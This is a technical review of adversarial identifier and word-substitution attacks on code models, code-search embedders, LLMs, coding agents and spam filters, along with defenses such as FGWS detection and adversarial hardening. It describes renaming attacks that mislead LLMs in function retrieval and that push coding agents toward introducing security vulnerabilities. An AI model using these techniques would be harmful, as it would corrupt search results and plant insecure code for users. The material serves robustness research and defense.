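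| Model attacked | No attack | Random tokens | Score | Java-small list | Java-med list | Java-large list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 0.369 | 0.310 | norm | **0.214** | 0.253 | 0.290 |
| | | | frequency | **0.235** | 0.248 | 0.279 |
| Java-med | 0.564 | 0.492 | norm | 0.359 | **0.349** | 0.433 |
| | | | frequency | 0.381 | **0.377** | 0.417 |
| Java-large | 0.608 | 0.488 | norm | 0.373 | 0.361 | **0.358** |
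| | | | frequency | 0.397 | 0.392 | **0.387** |

Every list from another collection beat the random-token control, though the margin varied a lot. The Java-small norm list brought the Java-med model down to 0.359, compared with 0.492 for random tokens. The Java-large norm list brought the Java-small model down to 0.290, only 0.020 below the control.

The results barely support Springer and colleagues' conclusion that norm lists transfer better than frequency lists. Over the six combinations in which the list and the model come from different collections, F1 averages 0.345 with norm and 0.352 with frequency (lower F1 means a stronger attack), and each score does better in three of the six. Norm's average lead is therefore 0.007, compared with 0.026 when the list and the model come from the same collection.

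When a list is moved to a model trained on more data, tokens chosen by norm lower F1 by 0.022 to 0.031 more than tokens chosen by frequency. On a model trained on less data, the frequency tokens lower it by 0.005 to 0.016 more. Using a list from another collection instead of the model's own weakens both attacks, raising F1 by an average of 0.038 for norm and 0.019 for frequency. Norm lists still have a slightly larger effect overall after the move, because their effect was larger to begin with.

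How well a token list works on another model depends more on the direction of transfer than on whether the tokens were chosen by embedding norm or corpus frequency. The Java-small norm list comes from only 11 projects, yet on the Java-large model its advantage over random tokens was 88% as large as that of the model's own list. When the Java-large norm list was used on the Java-small model, the figure was only 21%.

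One likely reason is that a token has to be fairly common in Java to be well trained in a small collection, so a larger collection will usually contain it too. Training on a large collection also gives long vectors to specialized words. `tournament`, `podam` and `reentry` have high norms in the Java-large model, but they may be rare or absent in the 11 projects of Java-small. Substitutes missing from the target model's vocabulary all become the same "unknown" token. Counting how many of the listed tokens are in the Java-small model's vocabulary would show how often this happens.

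Part of the loss could also come from list length rather than the choice of tokens. The Java-large norm list has 6,000 tokens, while the best length for the Java-small model was 1,000. Even the Java-small model's own top 6,000 would have done worse than its top 1,000. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the Java-large frequency list has 10,000 tokens. Cutting every list to its first 1,000 tokens would remove both problems.

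An attacker without access to the target has to train a surrogate to make a norm list, and an average gain of 0.007 in F1 hardly justifies that work. If a suitable surrogate already exists, norm is the better choice for a target that probably had more training data.

This is a mild test of transfer because all three models have the same architecture, split identifiers in the same way, do the same task and are tested on the same project. Java-large consists of top-starred GitHub projects, so it may well include many of the projects in other collections of popular Java code. A company's private code could have a quite different vocabulary.

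### The BiLSTM result

When Springer and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM, high-norm tokens were no more effective than random ones, even though the model's embedding norms vary with token frequency in the same way as code2seq's. This is the most important evidence against using norm as a general proxy for a token's effectiveness.

Springer and colleagues suspect that code2seq gives longer vectors to tokens with more impact because it sums token embeddings, but they say they have not yet found the full explanation. A BiLSTM can also give a token more weight through learned gates, which control how much of each token enters its memory.

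Summation also matters during the attack, because code2seq adds up five copies of a token before it applies any limit to the result. A BiLSTM processes the copies one at a time and limits the new contribution to each memory cell to between −1 and 1 at every step, so a very high-norm vector can't dominate the memory in one step. On code2seq, single high-norm tokens had little or no advantage over single random ones, so the two models may differ mainly in how repetition affects them.

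Two modified models would test the role of summation. One is a code2seq model that processes the tokens of an identifier with a small recurrent network, and the other is a BiLSTM that sums their embeddings first. If choosing tokens by embedding norm works because of summation, it should stop working on the modified code2seq and start working on the modified BiLSTM.

A cheaper test needs no retraining. Take a finished code2seq model and, during the attack, rescale the vector of every substitute to the same length:

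e′ = r · e / ‖e‖

where r is the average norm in the table. The attacker still chooses tokens by their original norms, but the model now receives vectors of equal length. If the high-norm tokens keep their advantage, it comes from their directions, and a long vector is only a sign that training gave the token a useful direction. If they lose it, length itself does the damage.

Some tokens probably do have a high impact on a BiLSTM, since tokens chosen by gradient did much more damage than random ones to the BiLSTM that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained. But choosing tokens by embedding norm doesn't find them.

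### Transformers and other tokenizers

There appears to be no published test of norm or frequency lists on CodeBERT, CodeT5 or a large language model for code. Attacks on these models choose names in other ways. For example, Duan and colleagues compare names using vectors from FastText, a separate word-embedding model.

There are two reasons to expect tokens chosen by embedding norm to work less well on transformers than on code2seq, though an experiment is needed to confirm this. First, normalization removes most of the difference in length between token vectors, as in GPT-2. Second, transformers for code process the tokens of an identifier at separate positions, so five copies of a token don't add up to one long vector as they do in code2seq.

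A more basic problem is that the target model may tokenize the chosen words differently. For example, an attacker might take `identify` from a code2seq list and repeat it five times to get `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify`. code2seq ignores case, so it uses the same embedding row all five times. Many transformer tokenizers distinguish capitals, so the target may use one row for `identify` and another for `Identify`. They may also split a rare word such as `podam` into `pod` and `am`, in which case the target has no row for the token that was scored.

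*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) points out that a long name can change the output of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT considerably because their tokenizers split it into several tokens. If the names from a list average eight tokens and the random names average five, a difference in impact may come from the token counts rather than the choice of names. A transfer test therefore has to match the two groups by token count in the target's tokenizer, not the surrogate's.

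### A code-search attack that transfers

Names chosen by other means can transfer between models that differ much more. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attack models that find code for a written query. These models compute one vector for the query and one for each code snippet, then rank the snippets by cosine similarity to the query. The attacker renames identifiers in an unrelated snippet so that it ranks near the top.

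In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the snippet is a function called `write_fits`. The attack renames the function to `load_fast` and one of its variables to `data`. The function still does the same thing, but its similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the surrogate, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times as large.

To choose a substitute t′ for a token t, the attack scores each allowed token in the surrogate's vocabulary by

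score(t′) = (e_t′ − e_t) · g + α · max_q (e_q · e_t′)

The vector g is the gradient of the similarity, summed over all occurrences of t in the identifier. The first term estimates how much the substitution will raise the similarity, much as DAMP does for a loss. The second term is the largest dot product between the substitute's embedding and that of any query token q, weighted by α = 0.1. Wang and colleagues repeat the procedure five times and keep the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate.

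Both terms are dot products, so a long vector helps a token only if it points in a favorable direction. Ranking tokens by norm does not take direction into account.

They tested the attack on 10,000 pairs from CosQA, each made up of a web search query about code and a Python snippet. The table shows the average rise in cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, and the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the order of the gains on the surrogate predicts their order on the target.

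| Target | Parameters | Rise, made on CodeT5+ | Correlation | Rise, made on OASIS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 110 million | 38.9 | – | 23.2 | 0.75 |
| OASIS | 1.5 billion | 18.2 | 0.59 | 13.7 | – |
| Nomic-embed-code | 7.1 billion | 39.3 | 0.56 | 28.4 | 0.84 |
| Voyage-code-3 | not public | 27.1 | 0.60 | 19.0 | 0.88 |

On Nomic-embed-code, the attack raises an unrelated snippet's average similarity to the query from 2 to about 41, nearly matching the correct snippet's 42. On Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model, it raises the unrelated snippet's similarity from 38 to about 65, below the correct snippet's 71.

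The effect on search results depends on how many snippets the attacker can change. When Wang and colleagues attacked 10% of the unrelated snippets for each query separately, Nomic-embed-code put the correct snippet first for 3% of queries, down from 74%. With one attacked snippet per query in a shared collection of 500, the correct snippet usually ranked lower than before but was still in the top five for 95% of queries, the same share as before the attack.

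CodeT5+ has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Nomic-embed-code has about 152,000, so the attack doesn't depend on a shared tokenizer, but sharing one may make its effect more predictable. OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 have almost identical tokenizers, and the correlations between OASIS and the other two are well above those for CodeT5+. The three models may have other things in common that explain the higher correlations, such as overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues don't establish what causes the transfer.

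A better correlation doesn't mean a stronger attack. The names made on CodeT5+ raised similarity more than the names made on OASIS on all three of the other models, including OASIS itself. The weight α may be part of the reason, because Wang and colleagues tuned it with CodeT5+ as the surrogate. Dot products depend on the norms in the embedding table, so a weight that suits one table can be much too small or too large for another.

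They also compared the transferred attack with two older ones on 1,000 pairs. On OASIS, DAMP used the model's own gradients and raised similarity by 10.5 in 81 minutes, while names made on CodeT5+ raised it by 18.7 in 47 minutes. On Voyage-code-3, CodeAttack, the query-based method by Jha and Reddy, raised similarity by 5.2 with 10.8 million calls to the model, while the CodeT5+ names raised it by 28.0 with 1,000 calls.

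These comparisons favor the newer attack because DAMP and CodeAttack were designed for other tasks, and neither has a term that favors words from the query. CodeAttack also used about 10,800 calls per pair here, although it succeeded with about 25 calls per program in its original code-repair test. The results show that an attacker can do well without access to the target, but not that transfer is generally better than a direct attack.

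### Meaning transfers better than gradients

Wang and colleagues then removed each term of the score in turn.

| Terms used | Rise on CodeT5+ | Rise on Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and query similarity | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| Query similarity only | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| Gradient only | 30.9 | 22.7 |

On the surrogate, removing either term weakens the attack by about 8 points. On Nomic-embed-code, removing the gradient weakens it by only 4 points, while removing the similarity to the query weakens it by almost 17. The gradient seems to contain much information specific to CodeT5+, while words related to the query have much the same effect on both models.

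Without the gradient, the attack often just copies words from the query into the code. An attacker could do much of this by hand, without any model. The names also work for queries they were not made for. The rise on Nomic-embed-code was still 35.0 when the query was a paraphrase in which about 41% of the tokens were new.

The targeted attacks on code2seq also relied on words related to the target output. Embedding norm and plain corpus frequency don't measure this relation, but class-relative frequency does for a given output. Tokens chosen by class-relative frequency may therefore transfer better in targeted attacks.

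The results on large language models are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a description and a set of functions, and asked which function matched the description. They replaced two of the wrong functions with adversarial versions created by attacking CodeT5+. The table gives accuracy averaged over five programming languages.

| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
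|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Query similarity only | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Gradient only | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Full attack without the style rule | 90.4% | 91.4% |

The style rule requires a new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one. Removing the rule made almost no difference to the embedding models, but the language models regained most of their accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incoherent names, which mislead language models less. If they are right, a name such as `answerAnswerAnswerAnswerAnswer` may have little effect on these models, although repetition was what made the norm and frequency lists effective on code2seq.

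### Random names on language models and coding agents

Random names can also do considerable damage to newer systems, so a list of chosen tokens still has to outperform them. *NameTrap* (2026) tested six coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit code. The attack renames identifiers to make the agent more likely to introduce a security vulnerability. Another agent writes the names with a particular type of vulnerability in mind, so it chooses them by meaning, not by norm or frequency.

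These names succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Success rates varied widely. For one type of vulnerability, random names succeeded in 60% of cases against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Random choice does even better when the attacker can try many names. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) renamed identifiers in code that a coding assistant includes in its prompt, and measured how often the model then failed a programming problem it had previously solved. They compared an unguided search with a guided one, which combines the renamings that most reduce the model's confidence. On 164 Python problems, the unguided search succeeded 44% to 94% of the time, depending on which of six open models they attacked. The guided search added about five percentage points on average.

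The unguided search needed between 90 and 501 queries per problem on average. With that many attempts, a candidate list can't raise the success rate much, at least on the weaker models. It could still be useful if it helped the search find a harmful name in fewer queries. Counting queries is a different test from the one on code2seq, where every method got a single substitute.

### Hardened copies

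A model trained to resist one kind of attack may not resist others. Training code2seq against gradient-based changes reduced the damage from those changes by 79% but the damage from the attack by Springer and colleagues by only 16%, leaving F1 at 0.240.

They also hardened the Java-small model against their own attack. For each training method, they made 15 attacked copies with tokens from the norm list, five for each form of name. They then trained the finished model on these copies for one more pass. The table shows F1 under attacks with the norm list.

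| Form of name | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| single | 0.362 | 0.382 |
| 5-diff | 0.263 | 0.370 |
| 5-same | 0.214 | 0.366 |

Hardening almost completely removed the effect of these names without reducing accuracy on ordinary code. But the training and the test used tokens from the same list of 1,000, so the model may have learned to ignore any variable name that doesn't fit, or only these 1,000 tokens. One could test this by attacking it with the tokens at ranks 1,001 to 2,000. One could also compute a new norm list from the hardened model, since the extra training has changed its embeddings.

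Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on CodeT5+ and found a large difference. They trained one copy of the model only on attacked snippets and another on a mixture of attacked snippets and ordinary search data. They then attacked each copy with names made on the original model and with new names made on that copy.

| Version of CodeT5+ | Correct snippet in the top five | Rise with names made on the original | Rise with names made on the copy |
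|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 39.9 | – |
| Attacked snippets only | 42.6% | −22.7 | 7.1 |
| Mixed training | 89.4% | 4.0 | 34.7 |

The mixed version seemed almost unaffected by the old names and searched as well as before, but new names made on it were nearly as effective as on the original model. These new names also worked on other models, raising similarity by 29.9 on Nomic-embed-code. The version trained only on attacked snippets resisted both old and new names but was no longer much use for search.

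Similarly, after Štorek and colleagues added attacked examples to the training data, their attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time on every model they tested. Anyone who hardens a model with a fixed norm list should therefore make a new list from the hardened model and attack it again. This takes three lines of code and one more run over the test set.

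## Word frequency in attacks on text classifiers

On code2seq, frequent substitutes did more damage than random ones. Attacks on text classifiers, in contrast, usually replace words with rarer ones. Most of these attacks don't choose words by frequency, though, so the rarity may be a side effect of where they look for synonyms.

### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured the frequency gap for four attacks on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative:

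- Random replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
- Prioritized also chooses positions at random, but it takes the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer.
- PWWS chooses synonyms in the same way and replaces the words that matter most to the model first.
- Genetic takes substitutes from a word's neighbors in an embedding space and improves a population of altered reviews step by step.

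They ran the attacks on 2,000 reviews from IMDb and on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, a collection of short review excerpts. They counted how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data. The table gives the average natural logarithm of these counts for attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The averages for substitutes exclude words that never occur in the training data.

| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Accuracy after attack |
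|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 7.6 | 4.4 | 87.3% |
| | Prioritized | 7.6 | 4.4 | 41.5% |
| | Genetic | 6.5 | 4.0 | 47.7% |
| | PWWS | 6.9 | 5.0 | 41.0% |
| SST-2 | Random | 5.4 | 4.0 | 87.2% |
| | Prioritized | 5.4 | 4.0 | 68.9% |
| | Genetic | 4.4 | 3.6 | 40.8% |
| | PWWS | 4.8 | 4.0 | 57.4% |

A difference of 1 on this scale is a factor of about 2.7 in frequency. The typical substitute was therefore 7 to 25 times rarer than the word it replaced on IMDb, and 2 to 4 times rarer on SST-2. Including the words that never occur in training widens every gap.

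### Synonyms are rarer to begin with

The Random attack has as large a frequency gap as any of the others, yet it barely lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. Since Random doesn't choose substitutes by their effect on the classifier, its gap must come from the available synonyms. Running text consists mostly of frequent words, but a list of synonyms contains each word once, however rare, so a randomly chosen synonym tends to be rarer than the word it replaces.

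Comparing Random with Prioritized shows what the search for harmful words adds, because both attacks draw from the same synonyms at random positions. On IMDb, the search brought RoBERTa's accuracy down from 87.3% to 41.5% without making the substitutes any rarer. On two older kinds of model, a CNN and an LSTM, it did lead to rarer words:

| Model | Dataset | Substitutes, Random | Substitutes, Prioritized | How much rarer |
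|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | IMDb | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 times |
| LSTM | IMDb | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 times |
| CNN | SST-2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 times |
| LSTM | SST-2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 times |
| RoBERTa | both | 4.4 and 4.0 | 4.4 and 4.0 | no difference |

A likely reason is that the CNN and the LSTM learned only from the reviews, apart from starting with pretrained word vectors. RoBERTa had already been trained on a huge amount of other text, so a word that is rare in the reviews may not be rare in the text RoBERTa learned from.

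The gap is also consistent with the code2seq results, because the two comparisons have different baselines. The text attacks compare the substitute with the word it replaces, while the code2seq comparison used a random token from the vocabulary. An average of 4.4 corresponds to about 80 occurrences in the IMDb training data, whereas around half of the distinct words in most text collections occur only once. A substitute can therefore be 25 times rarer than the original word and still be much more frequent than a typical random word.

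### Failed attacks and human attackers

If rare words caused the damage, successful attacks should have a larger frequency gap than failed ones. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, compared the two for attacks on a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb. They analyzed 170 examples written by 43 crowdworkers, along with automated attacks on the same reviews. They kept only examples that other crowdworkers judged to still express the original opinion. The table gives the average gap on the same logarithmic scale.

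| Attack | All | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 2.4 | none failed |

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, replaces words with near-synonyms from an embedding space. BAE takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, and SememePSO uses words that share units of meaning with the original word.

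Failed attacks had almost the same gap as successful ones, and the statistical test showed no effect of success. This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence against rarity as the main cause. Failed attacks also searched for harmful words, so rarity could have helped a little in every attempt without determining which ones succeeded. The choice of position seems to have mattered more. In the human attacks, success had a correlation of 0.26 with the replaced words' importance to the model.

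An effective attack doesn't require especially rare words. The crowdworkers' substitutes were only 1.8 times rarer than the originals, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. Crowdworkers needed about 11 queries per example, while SememePSO needed an average of 140,000 per successful example. Crowdworkers succeeded less often than the automated attacks overall, but the difference disappeared when examples also had to be natural, grammatical and true to the original opinion.

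### Rare substitutes often change the meaning

In one of the examples from 2020, PWWS changes "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changes from positive (99.9%) to negative (56.3%). The new words are rare, but they also have the wrong meanings here. "Impertinent" is a synonym of "smart" only in the sense of cheeky, and "odoriferous" fits "sweet" only as a description of a smell.

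Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news texts. Only 20% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word as used in the text, and 75% were synonyms of some other sense of it. A rare substitute may therefore cause a misclassification because it changes the meaning, and a frequent word with the wrong meaning might work just as well.

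Inserting random words of known frequency would help to separate the two explanations. To prepare such words, Chiang and Lee sorted BERT's vocabulary by frequency in the training data and took tokens from about rank 50 to 550 as frequent and from rank 10,000 to 10,500 as rare. They skipped the top 50 because these are mostly words like "the", which attacks seldom use as substitutes.

But they used the two groups to test the filters that attacks rely on to reject unsuitable substitutes, not to test the classifier. A filter based on word embeddings separated true synonyms from random frequent words with a score of 0.900, and from random rare words with a score of 0.919, where 1 is perfect. A filter that compares whole passages did much worse. After replacements with random frequent words, passages still had a similarity of roughly 0.80 or more to the original, while many attacks set the minimum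 at about 0.85 or lower. It remains untested which group would change more predictions.

### The frequency of word sequences

A common word can still be unusual in its context. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a review that says children will not "be impressed by" a film. Replacing "impressed" with "stunning" raises the word count from 6 to 22, but the training data contains "be impressed" once and "impressed by" four times, and never contains "be stunning" or "stunning by".

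An n-gram is a sequence of n neighboring words. For a text with L words, Lu and colleagues compute

Φₙ = (1 / (L − n + 1)) · Σ φ(g)

where φ(g) is the count of the n-gram g in the training data and the sum runs over all n-grams in the text. They say that an attack shows n-gram frequency descent if it lowers Φₙ. The table covers six attacks on CNN, LSTM and BERT models, using film reviews and news texts.

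| n | Φₙ fell | Φₙ stayed the same | Φₙ rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Pairs of words show the trend most clearly. With longer sequences, the count is often zero both before and after the attack.

However, these percentages have no control, and almost any careless substitution breaks up familiar word pairs. Lu and colleagues note that most substitutions lower Φₙ when n is large. To interpret the 93.5%, we would need to know how often a random synonym lowers Φ₂.

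They also ran an experiment that comes closer to using frequency as a selection rule. For each IMDb test review, they made two versions with random substitutions, one that lowered Φₙ and one that raised it. A CNN was about as confident in the correct answer on the frequency-raising versions as on the originals, but less confident on the frequency-lowering ones. This agrees with the CNN results from 2020, where the search for harmful synonyms led to rarer words. The frequency-lowering substitutes may also have been worse synonyms, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

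### Detecting attacks by frequency

Even if rarity doesn't cause the damage, it can reveal an attack. The detection rule by Mozes and colleagues, called frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), works as follows:

1. Find every word in the text whose training frequency is below a threshold.
2. Collect its WordNet synonyms and its six or eight nearest neighbors in an embedding space.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, if that is more frequent than the word itself.
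4. Run the model again and flag the text if its confidence in the original prediction falls by more than a set amount.

In the film example, the rule turns "impertinent" back into "smart" and "odoriferous" back into "sweet". The model's confidence in "positive" then returns to 99.9% and its confidence in "negative" falls from 56.3% to 0.1%, so the rule flags the text.

The table shows the share of successful attacks on RoBERTa that the rule caught and the share of unaltered texts that it wrongly flagged.

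| | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Prioritized | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| False alarms | 9.3% | 11.4% |

The false alarms matter if attacks are uncommon. If one IMDb review in a hundred came from a PWWS attack, only about one alarm in 13 would be real. With false alarms limited to 1% or 5%, the rule still caught 32% to 90% of attacks, depending on the limit, the attack and the dataset.

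High detection rates don't prove that low frequency caused the wrong predictions, because many other changes also undo an adversarial example. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) replaced 60% to 80% of the eligible words in a text with random synonyms, made 25 such versions and compared their combined prediction with the original one. This generally detected attacks better than FGWS. The method uses frequency only to leave the most common 2% to 5% of words unchanged, and doesn't look for rare ones.

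In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) trained BERT to recognize attacked texts. In the texts it flagged, they replaced rare words and some randomly chosen ones with frequent synonyms. Under the TextFooler attack, this raised accuracy on IMDb from 12.4% to 89.2%, but SAFER, an older defense that averages predictions over random synonym substitutions, reached 88.1%. On SST-2, both reached 75.6%. The newer defense was more than ten percentage points ahead on the other two datasets, but it also included training on attacked examples, which may account for the difference.

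An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare words, but attacks became much weaker when Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as frequent as the original word. They attribute this to the smaller choice of words. One could test whether rarity itself matters by giving another attack equally few substitutes without restricting their frequency.

Frequency can also replace the gradient in adversarial training. Lu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of synonyms, giving more weight either to those that raised the loss or to those that lowered Φ₂. Average accuracy under attack on IMDb was 10.7% with ordinary training, 68.2% with gradients and 69.3% with frequencies. The main comparison doesn't include randomly weighted synonyms, so much of the gain may come from training on synonyms of any kind. In a separate test that added altered texts to the training data, lowering Φ₂ worked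 best, and the benefit shrank as n increased.

### Class-relative frequency in spam filters

The best early test of frequency as a selection rule comes from email spam. In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words to a message so that a filter mistakes it for legitimate mail. The attack inserts words instead of substituting them, so the suspicious words stay in the message. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) compared three ways of choosing these words without access to the filter.

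One of the filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word w the weight

weight(w) = log( P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) )

and adds up the weights of a message's words. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. A word that occurs in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has weight log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, so adding it helps the spammer. A word that occurs in 30% of both has weight 0 and does nothing, although it is much more frequent. What matters to this filter is class-relative frequency.

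The other filter used maximum entropy, or logistic regression. It also adds up word weights, but it learns them jointly to best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to labeling errors.

The first attack added random dictionary words, so it serves as a random-token control. The second used the most frequent words in a collection of ordinary English. The third ranked words by their frequency in ordinary English relative to their frequency in a public archive of spam. Lowd and Meek assumed a spammer could not easily obtain legitimate mail, so they used English text in its place. The table shows how many words must be added to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

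| Choice of words | Source of English text | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | – | −132 | −555 |
| Frequent words | Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| | Usenet forums | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent relative to spam | Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
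| | Usenet forums | 257 | 149 |

A negative number means the words made a message look more like spam. Many spammers were already adding random words, so the filters had learned to associate unusual words with spam.

Plain frequency therefore beat the random control on both filters, in the same direction as on code2seq. But it was hardly practical, because in seven of the eight cases the attack needed more words than the list contained. The figures for those cases are extrapolated from the average weight of the listed words. The abstract's figure of 150 words or fewer for attacks without feedback from the filter refers to the best relative-frequency lists, with 112 and 149 words, not to plain frequent words.

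With the same source of text, ranking by relative frequency reduced the number of words by a factor of 2 to 14. Simple counts from public text were thus a useful proxy for the weights of a filter the attacker couldn't inspect. Naive Bayes is an especially easy case because its weights are ratios of frequencies, which an attacker with the filter's exact training data and settings could calculate.

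The lists differed in effectiveness between the two filters, even though both filters were trained on the same messages. Among the relative-frequency lists, the one built from Reuters news worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, while the Usenet list did the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of filter is in use can't tell which of the two lists to choose.

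Words found by querying the filter worked much better. The most thorough search needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, but it took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. A smaller search needed 59 words against naive Bayes, with about 3,000 test messages, and 20 against maximum entropy, with about 4,000. But retraining can quickly make such lists useless. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

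The results also fit those on code2vec, where a form of class-relative frequency did worse than random names in untargeted attacks but often beat gradient-based selection in targeted ones. A spammer's attack is targeted because the spammer needs the filter to output "legitimate".

### Tests on newer models

The closest recent successor to the good-word attack is in Tang and Li's *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). They looked for words that occur only in legitimate mail, the extreme case of class-relative frequency, and kept those that a gradient-based attack on a simpler classifier had changed the most. They added these words to spam, as a list or within sentences, and found that filters based on GPT-2 and BERT were vulnerable.

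Both models are several years old, and the filters processed only the first 32 tokens of a message. Adding 20 tokens at the beginning would leave room for at most 12 from the spam itself, so the attack could succeed by pushing spam text past the limit. Adding the same number of random words would show how much of the effect comes from truncation.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) supports using class-related scores to choose which words to replace, rather than which substitutes to use. Its attacks select words by how strongly an LSTM filter associates them with spam, and this worked better than the other scores in the comparison. Unlike simple word counts, this score requires a trained model.

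Researchers have repeatedly found the frequency gap in different attacks on CNN, LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the gap on a large language model from 2025 or 2026, or tested FGWS or plain frequency lists on one, although the literature is large enough that such work could exist. Existing attacks could be used to measure the gap. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks large language models through word substitution, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) compares original and attacked texts by part of speech and by the share of words replaced. Adding word counts to such a comparison would take little work.

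Deciding which text to count is harder. The studies of synonym attacks counted words in the classifier's own training data, such as 25,000 film reviews. A language model that classifies reviews from a written instruction has no such dataset, and the text it was trained on is usually not public. Counts from a large public corpus are the obvious replacement. On RoBERTa, however, the most harmful synonyms were no rarer in the classifier's training data than random ones, so there is little reason to expect rarity to have a strong effect on models trained on far more text.

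## Under-trained tokens in large language models

A large language model's vocabulary usually contains some tokens that appeared only a few times in its training data, or never. These under-trained tokens can make the model malfunction. Embedding norms help to find them, but the suspected tokens are those with the shortest vectors, whereas the substitutes chosen for code2seq have the longest.

### How a token can miss training

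Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The intermediate tokens stay in the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives the example of `TheNitrome` in GPT-2, a fragment of the username `TheNitromeFan`. The tokenizer encodes the full username as a single longer token, so the fragment rarely appears in the model's input.

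A single document can also add tokens to a vocabulary. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, has several long tokens of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. They come from one document that repeated this text to show how long Java variable names can be.

Under-trained tokens are more common when a model reuses another model's tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text, and both have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. These tokens include `SolidGoldMagikarp`, the best-known example, which Land and Bartolo did not confirm as under-trained in GPT-2.

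### What goes wrong

A glitch token is one that makes a model malfunction. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for glitch tokens by asking seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. GPT-3.5-turbo repeated `davidjl` as `justice` and often returned random characters for tokens made only of punctuation. Other mistakes were milder, such as repeating `romatic` as `romantic`. Answers to prompts with glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for prompts with normal tokens.

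Glitch tokens can also cause a model to answer an ordinary question incorrectly. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, about "TheNitrome", it wrote about curry dishes. When they added a space before "Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into `Nit` and `rome`, and the model answered correctly about the game studio Nitrome.

### Finding under-trained tokens from embeddings

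Land and Bartolo rank tokens by an indicator that depends on whether the model ties its embeddings. With untied embeddings, they use the norm of the input row, since the rows of unseen tokens shrink through weight decay or keep their initial length, which is typically small. With the `norms` array from the code2seq ranking, the candidates are

```python
suspects = np.argsort(norms)[:int(0.02 * len(norms))]   # shortest first
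```

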